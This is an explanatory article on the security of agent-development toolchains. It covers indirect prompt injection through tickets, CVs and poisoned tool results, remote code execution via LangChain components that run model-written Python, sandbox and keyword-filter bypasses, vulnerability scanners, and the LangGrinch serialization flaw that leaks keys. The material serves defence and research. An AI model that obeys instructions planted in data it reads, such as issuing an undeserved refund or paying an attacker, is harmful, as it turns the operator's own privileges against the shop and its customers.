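# Security of agent-development toolchains: LangChain, LangGraph, Langflow, Flowise, n8n and Node-RED

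## How agent toolchains connect a model to tools, and where attackers get in

Programmers use agent-development toolchains to turn a language model into an agent, a program that can look things up, run code, keep track of earlier steps and act in other systems. Some toolchains are agent frameworks, which are code libraries such as LangChain and LangGraph. Others are visual builders such as Langflow, Flowise, n8n and Node-RED, which are servers with a graphical editor where the user joins blocks into a working program. Both kinds connect the model to a company's databases, payment services and internal networks, and usually hold the passwords and keys for them. An attacker who gets control of the toolchain can use those passwords and keys too.

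A model without tools only takes in text and returns text. If a user asks it to sort out a faulty delivery, it can propose steps, but the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A framework takes over that work. LangChain describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning the prompt, the tools and any extra code that runs around each model call. The harness keeps the conversation history, retries failed calls and can pause until a person approves an action.

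Most of that harness is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, argue that many agent security failures come from the software around the model, not from the model's weights alone. They point to functions that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations, keys left in deployment files and overly broad permissions. Their evidence is two LangChain flaws from 2023 and a test set of 42 vulnerabilities they assembled themselves. They do not count real incidents, so "many" is only an informed judgement.

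### One tool call in a support agent

A shop might use an agent for customer support. The agent reads customer tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and triggers a Node-RED flow that sends out a return label. A flow is a program made in a visual builder from blocks called nodes. The developer wrote the agent with LangChain and LangGraph and gave it one tool for each job.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived broken. What happens next follows a loop that Anthropic's *How tool use works* and LangChain's *create_agent* set out in nearly the same terms:

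1. The application sends the model the ticket and a list of the available tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. The model never receives the code behind the tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that holds the name of the order-lookup function and the argument 4471. Nothing has happened yet in the shop's systems.
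3. The framework reads the name and the argument and runs the matching function, which logs in to the order database with the application's credentials.
4. The framework adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model asks for another tool, perhaps the refund, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool calls.

A few tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's own servers, but Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that developers wrote and run themselves. Unless the developer sets a lower limit, a LangChain agent can keep calling tools for up to 9,999 steps.

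The third step runs with the application's permissions, which allow it to read the order database and move the shop's money even though the customer has no right to do either. LangChain advises developers to assume that a model may use any credentials in every way their permissions allow. If a database account can delete records, for example, developers should assume that the agent may delete them. The schema helps only a little, because it can require the refund to be a number below 200 but cannot check whether the shop owes the customer anything.

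The fourth step matters because it adds the result of one tool to the text from which the model produces its next request. If the order record contains a delivery note that the customer typed, the model reads the note along with the price of the kettle. Security engineers use the term "untrusted input" for any data an attacker could have shaped, including model output produced after reading such data. The arguments of the refund call are therefore untrusted, even though they come from the shop's own agent.

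### Code frameworks, visual builders and the case of Node-RED

LangChain runs inside the developer's application and does not accept network connections itself, so the application controls who can talk to the agent. LangChain uses LangGraph to run the agent as a graph, in which one step calls the model, another executes the tools, and the connections between steps determine which step can follow which. LangGraph also supplies the checkpointer, which saves the agent's state to a database after each step. When the customer with the broken kettle writes again two days later, the application passes along the conversation's identifier, and the agent resumes with its history intact.

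A visual builder runs as a server that sends an editor to the user's browser, stores flows together with the credentials they need, and runs them when a request or another event arrives. Langflow and Flowise exist mainly for building language-model applications, while n8n automates business processes in general and offers models among its many nodes. All three let people build in an afternoon what would take a programmer days, but a person who can edit a flow can often make the server run code. A builder may run that code in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from the host's files, secrets and network. If there is no sandbox, or the code can escape it, anyone who can edit a flow can effectively control the machine.

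Node-RED is older than the language models that now use it. According to Node-RED, Nick O'Leary and Dave Conway-Jones started it at IBM in early 2013 as a side project to visualise how messages moved between topics in MQTT, a messaging protocol common among connected devices. It grew into a general tool for event-driven programs, in which a flow reacts when a sensor reports a value or a web request comes in. It runs on machines as small as a Raspberry Pi, and much of its use is in industry. Its editor lets users write JavaScript functions in a text box and deploy the finished flow with one click.

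Node-RED was linked to language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets a model application discover and call tools on a separate server. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. FlowFuse (2025), a company that O'Leary founded around Node-RED, released nodes that add MCP to the builder. The shop's label flow would begin with one of these nodes, which gives the agent a tool name, a description and a schema. When the model calls the tool, the arguments enter the flow as a message, the flow books the courier, and a second node returns the answer. FlowFuse's *MCP Tool* notes that such a tool can do anything a Node-RED flow can do. The developer can mark the tool as read-only, but this is a hint and does not restrict the flow.

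Community packages can connect Node-RED to a model in either direction. The *node-red-contrib-mcp* package runs the whole agent loop inside Node-RED, which calls the model. The *@frtnbach/node-red-contrib-mcp-server* package lets an outside assistant call Node-RED flows, and its optional administrator tools also let the assistant read and deploy them.

### Four ways into the ticket agent

Attackers can reach the shop's system through the builder's network interface, the saved state, installed packages or the text the model reads, and only the last of these routes requires tricking the model.

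Such an attack can begin with a complaint about a kettle, submitted through the shop's public ticket form, in which the attacker also asks the model to refund an order that does not qualify. If the model complies, it outputs an ordinary refund call and the framework executes it, without any component malfunctioning. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a ticket or a web page, change what the model does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

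His title refers to an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so the database treats the data only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given, regardless of who wrote it. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can manipulate into acting on their behalf. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection entirely. He measures the damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, which for the shop means issuing refunds on any order and return labels at the shop's expense.

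*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness further back, to computers that keep code and data in the same memory. The paper also considers an attacker who controls an outside service and never writes to the agent. In its example, a traveller's agent searches for flights, and a compromised search tool returns a result whose notes field contains an instruction to pay the attacker $500. A courier's tracking page could carry similar instructions to the shop's agent. The risk is greater if a tool executes its arguments. For example, if the developer lets the model write the database query for the order lookup, anyone who can steer the model with a ticket can in effect write queries against the order database.

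An attacker can also get in through the builder's network interface, without involving the language model. The Node-RED server accepts connections from the staff who edit flows and from the agent that triggers them. If the editor has no password, or a flaw lets the attacker bypass the login, the attacker can create a new flow, add a node that runs code and deploy it. This is remote code execution, the ability to run commands of one's choice on a server over the network, and it lets the attacker look for the credentials that other flows use. A less serious failure would be a label flow that accepts requests from anyone, which would let an attacker order labels at the owner's cost without access to the editor.

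Saved state is a less obvious target. To resume a conversation, LangGraph rebuilds program objects from data stored by the checkpointer. This process, called deserialization, is dangerous when the stored data can determine which objects the program builds, because building certain objects runs code. An attacker who can write to the checkpoint database, or who finds a flaw in how the application searches it, may be able to plant an entry that runs code when the agent loads it, even if the model never reads it. Applications also store and reload the model's own output, so an attacker may use a ticket to steer the model into producing specially shaped data. The damage still happens in the code that rebuilds the data.

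The last group of attacks comes through installed packages. The shop wrote only a small part of the code that its agent runs. LangChain, the database driver and the payment client all come from public registries, as do many of the more than 5,000 nodes that Node-RED users have shared. This code generally runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a poisoned release, the release can copy the shop's keys before the first ticket arrives, without involving the model. An MCP server run by a stranger is harder to classify because it is both somebody else's code and a source of text. Its tool descriptions go into the model's prompt, and its operator can plant instructions in them. Zhang, Nian and Zhao's scanner looks for such poisoned descriptions, among other flaws.

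### CVE numbers, CVSS scores and the KEV catalogue

Most of the names and numbers used for flaws in these products come from three public systems. A CVE identifier is a unique public label for one known vulnerability. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an authorised body assigns the identifier. That body may be the vendor, an open-source project or a research group. The identifier lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not indicate the flaw's severity.

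That judgement comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates severity from 0 to 10 and counts 9.0 or more as critical. The figure in most headlines is the Base score, which covers only properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether a user has to do something first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit organisation that owns the system, warns against using the Base score alone to assess risk. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database publishes only Base scores and assumes the worst case when information is missing, so a vulnerability about which the vendor discloses no details gets a 10.0.

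The CVSS Base score does not account for how many installations are affected. A flaw in Node-RED would receive the same score whether the affected version ran on ten servers or ten thousand, and whether those servers were behind a firewall or on the open internet. A flaw in LangChain may affect only applications that call one particular function, but the score is no lower if few applications call it. CVSS has further metrics for active attacks and local conditions, but FIRST leaves it to each organisation to apply them, and the adjusted score describes only that organisation's position. Researchers usually estimate how many deployments are exposed by scanning the internet for servers that respond like Langflow or n8n. These scans miss private networks and often cannot detect whether a risky setting is switched on. They rarely detect LangChain, because it is a library that runs inside other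 programs.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used or tried to use. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and the affected organisation has a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to observe intruders), but scanning for vulnerable servers and publishing demonstration code do not. An entry therefore shows that somebody has tried to exploit the flaw, but not how many victims there were. A missing entry is even weaker evidence, because an attack that nobody noticed or reported would not be listed.

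## LangChain components that run model-written code, and the scanners built to find such flaws

The ticket agent's model only fills in arguments for functions that a programmer wrote. Two LangChain components from 2023, LLMMathChain and PALChain, instead asked the model to write Python code and ran it on the application's server. The two LangChain flaws that Zhang, Nian and Zhao cite are CVE-2023-29374 in LLMMathChain and CVE-2023-36258 in PALChain. Public records give each a severity score of 9.8.

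### From a maths question to a command on the server

A language model may struggle to answer a mathematical problem directly. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains that frameworks get around this by having the model write code that solves the problem, then running the code and returning the result. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that does this for maths problems users type in ordinary language.

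Suppose a user asks what 17 kettles cost at £34.50 each with 12% off. The framework puts the question into a prompt template, which is fixed text with instructions to reply in Python. The model returns a line of code that multiplies the numbers. The framework passes it to `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as a program, and the application displays the output. The user never deals with the model directly and may not know that any code ran.

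An attacker types a request for a different program into the same box. If the model writes that program, the framework runs it, because nothing between the model and `exec` checks that the code does arithmetic. *Generative AI Models* gives as examples code that encrypts a connected database and code that sends its contents to the attacker. The attacker needs to control only the question, and can write the attack in plain English with little knowledge of computer security.

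The damage depends on what the application's account can reach. Liu and colleagues found that most applications kept their OpenAI keys in the server's environment variables, where a very short program could read and steal them. They also installed a vulnerable application on their own machine to see what an attacker could do to its other users. After breaking in, they rewrote its source file to give later visitors false answers and, in another test, to copy the API keys that visitors typed in, neither of which those visitors would have noticed.

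LangChain changed LLMMathChain to evaluate arithmetic expressions with a numerical library instead of running general Python. It moved PALChain to a separate package, langchain-experimental. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) invites vulnerability reports for the company's open-source repositories with roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day, but excludes langchain-experimental as a non-production repository.

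There is a case for this exclusion, because a component built to run model-written Python will always let anyone who can steer the model run Python, and no patch can remove that without removing the feature. But developers do put such components on the internet. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for six such functions, four of them from LangChain, and found 453 repositories that used them. A developer who uses code from langchain-experimental should assume that outside researchers have little incentive to examine it, and that LangChain may not treat what they find as a vulnerability.

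### Why filtering the code was a weak remedy

Refusing to run model-written code that contains a dangerous word, such as the name of the Python module that runs system commands, works poorly because Python offers many routes to the same function. Every Python object has a link to its class, and from there code can move through other loaded classes to the blocked function without containing the forbidden name. If a permitted library has imported the forbidden module, the code can reach it through that library. Code that runs inside the same program as the filter may also be able to overwrite the filter's variables.

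The developers of PandasAI, a library that answers questions about data tables, built their own sandbox to restrict the keywords, functions and environment available to the code. Liu and colleagues bypassed it by prompting the model to ignore its template and then to write code that got around the restrictions indirectly. LlamaIndex, another agent framework, fixed a similar flaw in its table-query component, but the same researchers bypassed the fix through a third-party library.

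Filtering the user's question is no easier, since many differently worded requests can produce the same code. Long templates gave some accidental protection. PandasAI surrounds each question with detailed instructions about the table, and a short malicious request among them often failed to produce the code the attacker wanted. Some rewording of the request was enough to overcome this.

A sturdier approach is to run the code where it can do little harm. Two of the applications that Liu and colleagues tested used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the visitor's own browser, so the code never touched the server. The first visit was slow because the browser had to download a Python interpreter, and the choice of libraries was limited. The agent program AutoGPT ran model-written code in a Docker container, which isolates a process from the rest of the machine, but other researchers had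 earlier found a way to escape the container by overwriting its configuration file (CVE-2023-37273).

### Tracing calls backwards from `exec`

Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith to find every component that runs model-written code, including unreported ones. They presented their study at the security conference CCS in October 2024. LLMSmith uses static analysis, which examines source code without running it. LangChain alone had more than 1,600 Python files at the time, and PyCG, a general tool that maps which functions call which, had produced no result for it after 24 hours.

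LLMSmith saves time by tracing calls backward from dangerous functions such as `exec`. It searches for files that mention such a function, maps the calls in those files only, and notes which functions lead to it. It then searches for files that mention those functions, and repeats the process until it reaches a function that application developers call directly. One such chain in LangChain runs from `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which builds an agent for questions about a data table, through the agent and its Python tool to `exec`.

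LLMSmith extracted 51 of these chains across 11 frameworks, and the researchers could use 44 of them to run code of their choice. Several chains often led to the same flaw, so the researchers counted 20 flaws. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed reading and writing arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. AutoGPT was the only framework with chains but no counted flaw, because of its containers.

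Five of the flaws were in LangChain version 0.0.232. The study lists PALChain under CVE-2023-36095, but Zhang, Nian and Zhao give it a different number. Three other LangChain functions share a single number. Counting CVE identifiers is therefore a poor guide to how many flawed components a framework has.

A framework flaw matters only if an application exposes it to attackers, so Liu and colleagues next looked for public applications. They chose 24 whose source code they could read and 27 from app directories and social networks whose code was mostly hidden. A model can generate plausible output for a program that never ran, so they had to test whether each application ran code. They asked for results that a model is very unlikely to produce without running code, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty of the 51 applications passed this test for code execution.

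The researchers broke into 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen let them run code on the server, and one let them manipulate database queries. They gained full remote control of 14 servers and could become the administrator on four of those. Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks worked with a plain request, without trying to override the model's instructions or evade a sandbox.

The researchers picked applications that seemed likely to contain these components, so the one-third success rate does not apply to model applications in general. It also counts 13 applications that did not work as failures. The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 38 that did work. The success rate was 58.3% for applications whose source code was available and 11.1% for those the researchers had selected by description. Nine of the 27 applications in the second group could not run code at all, which explains part of the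 gap.

### Taint analysis on a refund calculator

LLMSmith can establish that a chain of calls reaches `exec`, but not that an attacker's text travels along it. Liu and colleagues checked that part by hand. Taint analysis automates the check by marking untrusted input and following it through the program. Suppose the shop's developer adds this tool to the ticket agent:

```python
@tool
def refund_total(formula: str) -> str:
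    """Work out a refund, for example 34.50 * 2."""
    cleaned = formula.strip()
    total = eval(cleaned)
    return f"Refund due: {total}"
```

The model supplies `formula` after reading a customer's ticket, so the analysis marks it as tainted and treats it as a source, a point where tainted data enters the program. The next line removes spaces from both ends and stores the result in `cleaned`, which is still tainted because removing spaces does not make the text safe. The function `eval` computes the value of a Python expression and, like `exec`, can run an attacker's code, so it is a sink, a place where tainted data does damage. The analysis has found a path from source to sink and issues a warning.

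The developer can fix the tool by asking the model for a price and a quantity, converting each to a number with Python's `float`, and multiplying them in the tool's own code. `float` raises an error for anything that is not a number, so no program text can get past it. Security engineers use the term "sanitizer" for a step that makes tainted data safe for a particular sink.

A scanner has to infer which steps are sanitizers, and it can be wrong. Agent Audit, a scanner by Zhang, Nian and Zhao, gives each finding a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 inside functions marked `@tool` and at 0.55 elsewhere, because a model is more likely to supply a tool's input. Agent Audit shows a warning for scores of 0.60 or higher and hides findings below 0.30. If it finds a sanitizer, it multiplies the score by 0.20. Its list of sanitizers includes `isinstance`, the Python function that checks a value's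 type.

Suppose the developer keeps `eval` and adds an `isinstance` check that `formula` is text. The check gives no protection, because malicious code is text too. Yet on the published figures, the score would drop from 0.90 to 0.18, and the finding would disappear from the report unless another rule raised it again.

The developer could also weaken the warning by moving the `eval` line into a helper function. Agent Audit follows data only within one function, so it would not connect the helper to the tool that calls it. The helper would start at 0.55, which is enough for an informational note but not a warning.

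### Recall, precision and the cost of false alarms

A scanner's recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are real. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws that Zhang, Nian and Zhao assembled and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms.

Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from the choice of flaws. Ten of the 42 flaws concern configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, for which Semgrep has no rules. Another 12 are exposed credentials, and Semgrep found one of them. Agent Audit found all 19 flaws in the injection and code execution group. But the same people wrote the scanner and the test, and 22 small samples may be easier to scan than a large product.

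Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used a harder test. They wrote a set of rules called ClawAudit for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can use the shell, files and stored passwords. OpenClaw's developers had published 446 security advisories with usable source code. The researchers based their rules on the 229 published before 1 April 2026 and ran the finished rules once on the 217 that came later, which made it hard to tune the rules to the test.

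They added the rules to Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, and to CodeQL, which runs queries over a database of the program's structure and can follow some relations between functions. Both tools improved sharply on the later advisories:

| Scanner | Recall without ClawAudit | Recall with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the low starting figures to the scanners' standard rules, which cover the usual operations of web applications. The rules have few patterns for assembling prompts, loading add-on skills or fetching addresses that a model supplied, which agents also do. Their measure of success was generous, though, because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning concerned something else.

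The rules did worst on incomplete denylists, where a program's list of blocked inputs lacks a dangerous entry. With ClawAudit, Semgrep found 37.5% of these and CodeQL found 50%. Code with a missing entry looks like correct code, and only someone who knows what the list should contain can spot the gap. Scanners have the same difficulty with the filters that developers put in front of `exec`. A scanner may confirm that a filter is present, but it has no good way to tell whether an attacker can get around it.

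Precision was a bigger problem. On the full OpenClaw code as of June 2026, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised 3,473 findings and CodeQL raised 3,756. A reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool and judged three from each to be real, a precision of 12%. At ten minutes per finding, reviewing the Semgrep findings alone would take about 580 hours. The precision figure is rough because one person judged only 50 findings. The reviewer also counted a finding as real if the code matched the flaw the rule described, without demonstrating an attack.

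All six real findings came from narrow rules, such as one that flags sandboxes that are off by default. The rules that produced the most findings produced no real ones in the sample. Many of these rules treat a variable as attacker-controlled because of its name, so a variable called `path` can trigger a warning even when its value comes from the program. A team with little time could start with the narrow rules and leave the others until it has a better way to filter their findings.

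ClawAudit's figures do not apply directly to LangChain, because OpenClaw is a complete program written mostly in TypeScript and JavaScript, while LangChain is a library whose permissions depend on the application that uses it. People who report flaws in LangChain have to sort scanner findings themselves, because the project requires manual validation and a demonstrated impact for each one and rejects reports generated mostly by automated tools.

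### Running the agent to test a suspected flaw

Scanners can also reduce false alarms by attacking a running copy of the agent and keeping only the flaws they can exploit. AgentFuzz, from the paper *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (USENIX Security 2025), tests agents for flaws in which tainted data reaches a sink. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for a wider range of weaknesses and also takes the agent's defences into account.

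Their system, AgentLens, first draws a graph of the agent. The nodes are components such as the model interface, the tools and the memory, and each link records that one component calls another or passes data to it. AgentLens then adds known weaknesses from public vulnerability databases, suspected ones from a model-assisted review of the source code, and any guardrails it finds, such as a permission check before a command. It uses the graph to find routes from an outside input to a dangerous operation. For each route, it prepares an attack and places it in a realistic conversation of several turns, because many operations become available only partway through a task. It reports a flaw only if the execution results show that the attack succeeded.

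Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five widely used open-source agents, most of them coding assistants. It proposed 70 routes, of which they confirmed 44 (about 63%) as flaws, and took around 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the flaws have received CVE identifiers. The 63% precision isn't directly comparable with ClawAudit's 12%, because AgentLens had already narrowed its search to complete routes before the count began. Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed.

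On Langflow, the visual builder, AgentLens confirmed 11 flaws, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. Agent Audit scored 40 out of 42 on small samples, so such scores may predict little about results on a large product. However, AgentLens's developers ran the comparison, and it covers only one program. It also counts only working attacks, which puts Agent Audit at a disadvantage because it does not attempt attacks.

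### What source code leaves out

The code of `refund_total` does not show whether the shop runs it in a locked-down container or on the server that holds the order database. It also does not show which account runs the agent or who can submit a ticket. Some of this may be in configuration files, and Agent Audit reads several kinds, including those that grant an MCP server access to folders. But an administrator can change a firewall rule or an environment variable on the server without touching any file the scanner receives. These settings can determine how severe a flaw is. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an attacker could keep control of a server only if the server could make outbound connections.

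The code also doesn't show how the model will behave. An attack on the maths application succeeds only if the model writes the harmful program. Whether it does can change when the developer switches to another model or rewords the template, even if the path from question to `exec` stays the same. Running the agent gives some evidence, but an attack may fail only because the tester chose the wrong words. A developer is safer assuming that the model will eventually write whatever an attacker wants, and treating any open path to `exec` as a flaw.

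Taint analysis also does little against indirect prompt injection that uses a tool as intended, such as the ticket that asks for an undeserved refund. A rule that treated every refund as a sink would flag every legitimate refund too.

### How common these flaws are, and how hard to repair

Most vulnerabilities in software for language models do not involve the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from 230 open-source components. Five researchers read the records and judged that 2,772 had nothing specifically to do with language models. Another 75 were in model-related software but worked without any action by the model, such as a model file that runs code when a program loads it. Only 41 required the model to act as part of the attack.

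In 20 of these 41 vulnerabilities, the largest group, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written, as in LLMMathChain. In seven more, the model wrote a database query. Seven involved a harmful tool call, and the remaining seven arose when software displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. Ma and colleagues rate 51.2% of the 41 as critical, a larger share than among the other vulnerabilities they examined, though their abstract and main text disagree about how much larger. They took their 230 components from the list of a bug-bounty platform, which pays researchers for finding flaws, so the sample probably leans towards the flaws that earn the most.

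Ma and colleagues, who call their dataset LiLCVE, also tested whether coding agents could repair these flaws. They combined five repair agents with four models and gave each of the 20 combinations a description of the flaw. On average, the share of correct repairs on the first attempt was 10.8% lower for flaws that need the model than for conventional ones. Sixteen of the 20 combinations failed on every case in at least one category of flaw. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests.

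The maths application shows why passing both is difficult. Deleting the call to `exec` stops the attack but also stops the application from answering questions, while a filter that allows every legitimate calculation may also allow an attack. A good repair has to replace general Python with something narrower that can still do the calculations, as LangChain did with LLMMathChain. Whoever writes the repair must therefore decide what the feature is for, which may not be clear from the vulnerable code.

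Researchers have paid less attention to the security of running model-written code than to attacks on the model's input. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of language-model agents. About 66% dealt mainly with the model's input, including prompt injection and jailbreaking. Four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. By a separate count, three papers concerned the security of code execution.

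The imbalance is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Hossain and colleagues assigned each paper to its primary type of vulnerability, so a study that used prompt injection to run code could count under the model's input. Their search also required terms for agents, so it may have missed work on simpler applications. The review ends in December 2025 and therefore does not cover Agent Audit, AgentLens, ClawAudit or LiLCVE, which all appeared in 2026.

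## LangChain serialization: model output treated as a trusted object

LLMMathChain and PALChain were dangerous because they ran Python the model had written. In December 2025, LangChain disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw that affected applications with no such component. Also known as LangGrinch, it has a severity score of 9.3. The flaw was in langchain-core, the package LangChain's other Python packages build on, and could leak a server's keys when an application saved and reloaded its own data.

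A researcher at the security company Cyata (2025) found the flaw while auditing the loading code. The mistake was a missing step in the saving code, which nobody had noticed for two and a half years. LangChain paid a $4,000 reward through the bug-bounty platform Huntr, where its earlier rewards had not exceeded $125.

### How LangChain saves an object

A running agent holds its messages, prompt templates and model settings as program objects. To store or send them, LangChain converts them into a dictionary with `dumpd` or a JSON string with `dumps`. `load` rebuilds the objects from a dictionary, and `loads` rebuilds them from a JSON string.

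LangChain saves each object as a dictionary marked with a reserved key, `lc`, and a second entry that gives the type. If the type is "constructor", the dictionary also names a class, such as the one for a model's reply, and lists the arguments for building it. If the type is "secret", the dictionary holds only the name of a credential, so the saved copy doesn't contain its value. The loader looks up the name and restores the value.

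Ordinary data goes through the same functions, so the design is safe only if the loader can distinguish LangChain's own marked dictionaries from a user's dictionary that contains the same key. Programmers usually solve this by escaping, which means altering ordinary data when saving it so that the loader won't mistake it for marked data, but `dumps` and `dumpd` did not do this.

### Two dictionaries, saved and loaded

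Suppose the ticket agent saves a dictionary with a customer's name and the order number 4471. `dumps` writes both entries as JSON. `loads` reads them, finds no reserved key and returns the same dictionary.

An attacker then gets another dictionary into the same data, with the reserved key, the type "secret" and the name of the environment variable that holds the shop's OpenAI key. `dumps` writes it out unchanged, as it did with the customer's details. This time `loads` finds the reserved key and treats the dictionary as a secret that LangChain itself saved.

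*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), written for the security company Cyera, reproduces the loader's code. The loader first checks the developer's list of secrets, if there is one. If the name isn't there, it searches the server's environment variables, provided that `secrets_from_env` is on, as it was by default before the patch. The loader then replaces the attacker's dictionary with the value it finds, which puts the shop's real key in the conversation data.

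A marked dictionary of the type "constructor" makes the loader build an object with arguments the attacker chose. The loader already accepted only classes from approved packages, and most of those classes do nothing harmful when a program builds them. Cyata found an exception in ChatBedrockConverse, a client for Amazon's model service, which sends a web request as soon as the program creates it. The attacker can set the address and have the loader put an environment variable into one of the request's headers. The attacker's server could therefore receive a key stored in that variable, even if the attacker never sees the agent's replies.

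### Whether the flaw allowed remote code execution

The Cyata researcher who discovered the flaw hoped to find remote code execution but did not confirm a direct route to it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* goes further, stating that the flaw lets remote attackers run arbitrary code.

The route to code execution that Cyata did find depends on how the application uses the loaded object. The approved classes included PromptTemplate, which can use Jinja2, a template language that can run Python when a program fills in a template. An attacker could make the loader build such a template, but the code would run only if the application then filled it in. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. Those ratings fit leaked keys, the established danger, better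 than full control of a server, which would also let an attacker change its data or shut it down.

### From a customer's ticket to the response metadata

The attacker needs a field that holds structured data. If they type something that looks like a marked dictionary into the ticket form, LangChain saves and loads it as text.

Besides the text, LangChain's object for a model reply includes `additional_kwargs`, which holds extra data that does not fit the standard fields, and `response_metadata`, which holds details about the response. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory in full, calls fields like these the most common attack route because an attacker can influence them through prompt injection.

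In the shop, the attack would start with instructions hidden in a ticket. The model reads them and produces output that ends up as a marked dictionary in `additional_kwargs`. To show staff the agent's progress live, the shop's developer has used an older LangChain function that saves and reloads each event internally. The loader finds the marker and replaces the dictionary with the key. The developer never called `load` and may not know that anything was loaded.

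An attacker may not be able to get the marked dictionary from the ticket into the metadata. The model has to follow the ticket's instructions, and the software connecting LangChain to the model provider has to place the output in the metadata field as a dictionary. The advisory's demonstration starts with the dictionary already in the program's data, and Cyata withheld its working exploit to give security teams time. Neither published account shows how often an attack through text alone would succeed.

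### The 12 affected flows and the conditions for an attack

LangChain's advisory lists 12 ways in which an application could reach the vulnerable code. ("Flow" here means a path through the library, and has nothing to do with the flows of a visual builder.) They fall into five groups:

| Kind of feature | Affected flows | Possible source of marked data |
|---|---|---|
| Live progress and logs | `astream_events` version 1; `astream_log` | Model replies |
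| Direct use of the save and load functions | Saving untrusted data and loading it again; loading untrusted data directly | Anything the application accepts |
| Chat history | `RunnableWithMessageHistory` | Earlier messages |
| Stored documents and cached replies | `InMemoryVectorStore.load`; the langchain-community caches; `create_lc_store` and `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with byte stores | Documents or replies in storage |
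| Shared prompts and recorded runs | `hub.pull`; `StringRunEvaluatorChain`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` | Other people's prompts, logs of earlier runs |

An application with a vulnerable version of langchain-core was open to attack only if it used one of the 12 affected flows on data an attacker could shape. Version 2 of `astream_events`, for example, was not vulnerable. Short accounts of the flaw tend to omit this condition. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Critical ‘LangGrinch’ vulnerability in langchain-core puts AI agent secrets at risk* (2025) could apply to every LangChain agent. Microsoft explains the marker and tells users to update, but does not list the affected features.

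To steal a key, an attacker also needed the environment lookup to be on and the key to be in an environment variable whose name they knew or could guess. Guessing was probably easy, since many applications use the same names for the same keys. The attacker then had to extract the value, either through something the application displayed or through a class that makes a web request. A shop that kept its payment key out of the agent's environment would not have lost it through this lookup.

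A team can use these conditions to decide how urgently to investigate a past leak, but they are a poor reason to delay the update. Cyata warns that a quick code review could miss a route to the loader because LangChain's behaviour is complex.

### What the December patch changed

LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 with four changes. One corrects the original mistake, and the other three limit what an attacker can do if a marked dictionary still reaches the loader. The advisory credits Tokarev and another researcher with the findings that led to those three.

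The fix adds the missing escape by making `dumps` and `dumpd` wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key. According to LangChain, the loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. An attacker gains nothing by supplying their own wrapper, because the loader treats those contents the same way.

Escaping protects data only if the patched functions saved it. If an older version wrote a cache entry, or an attacker wrote a file directly, any marked dictionary inside has no escaping wrapper, so the loader has to provide the protection. LangGraph's saved state has a related problem.

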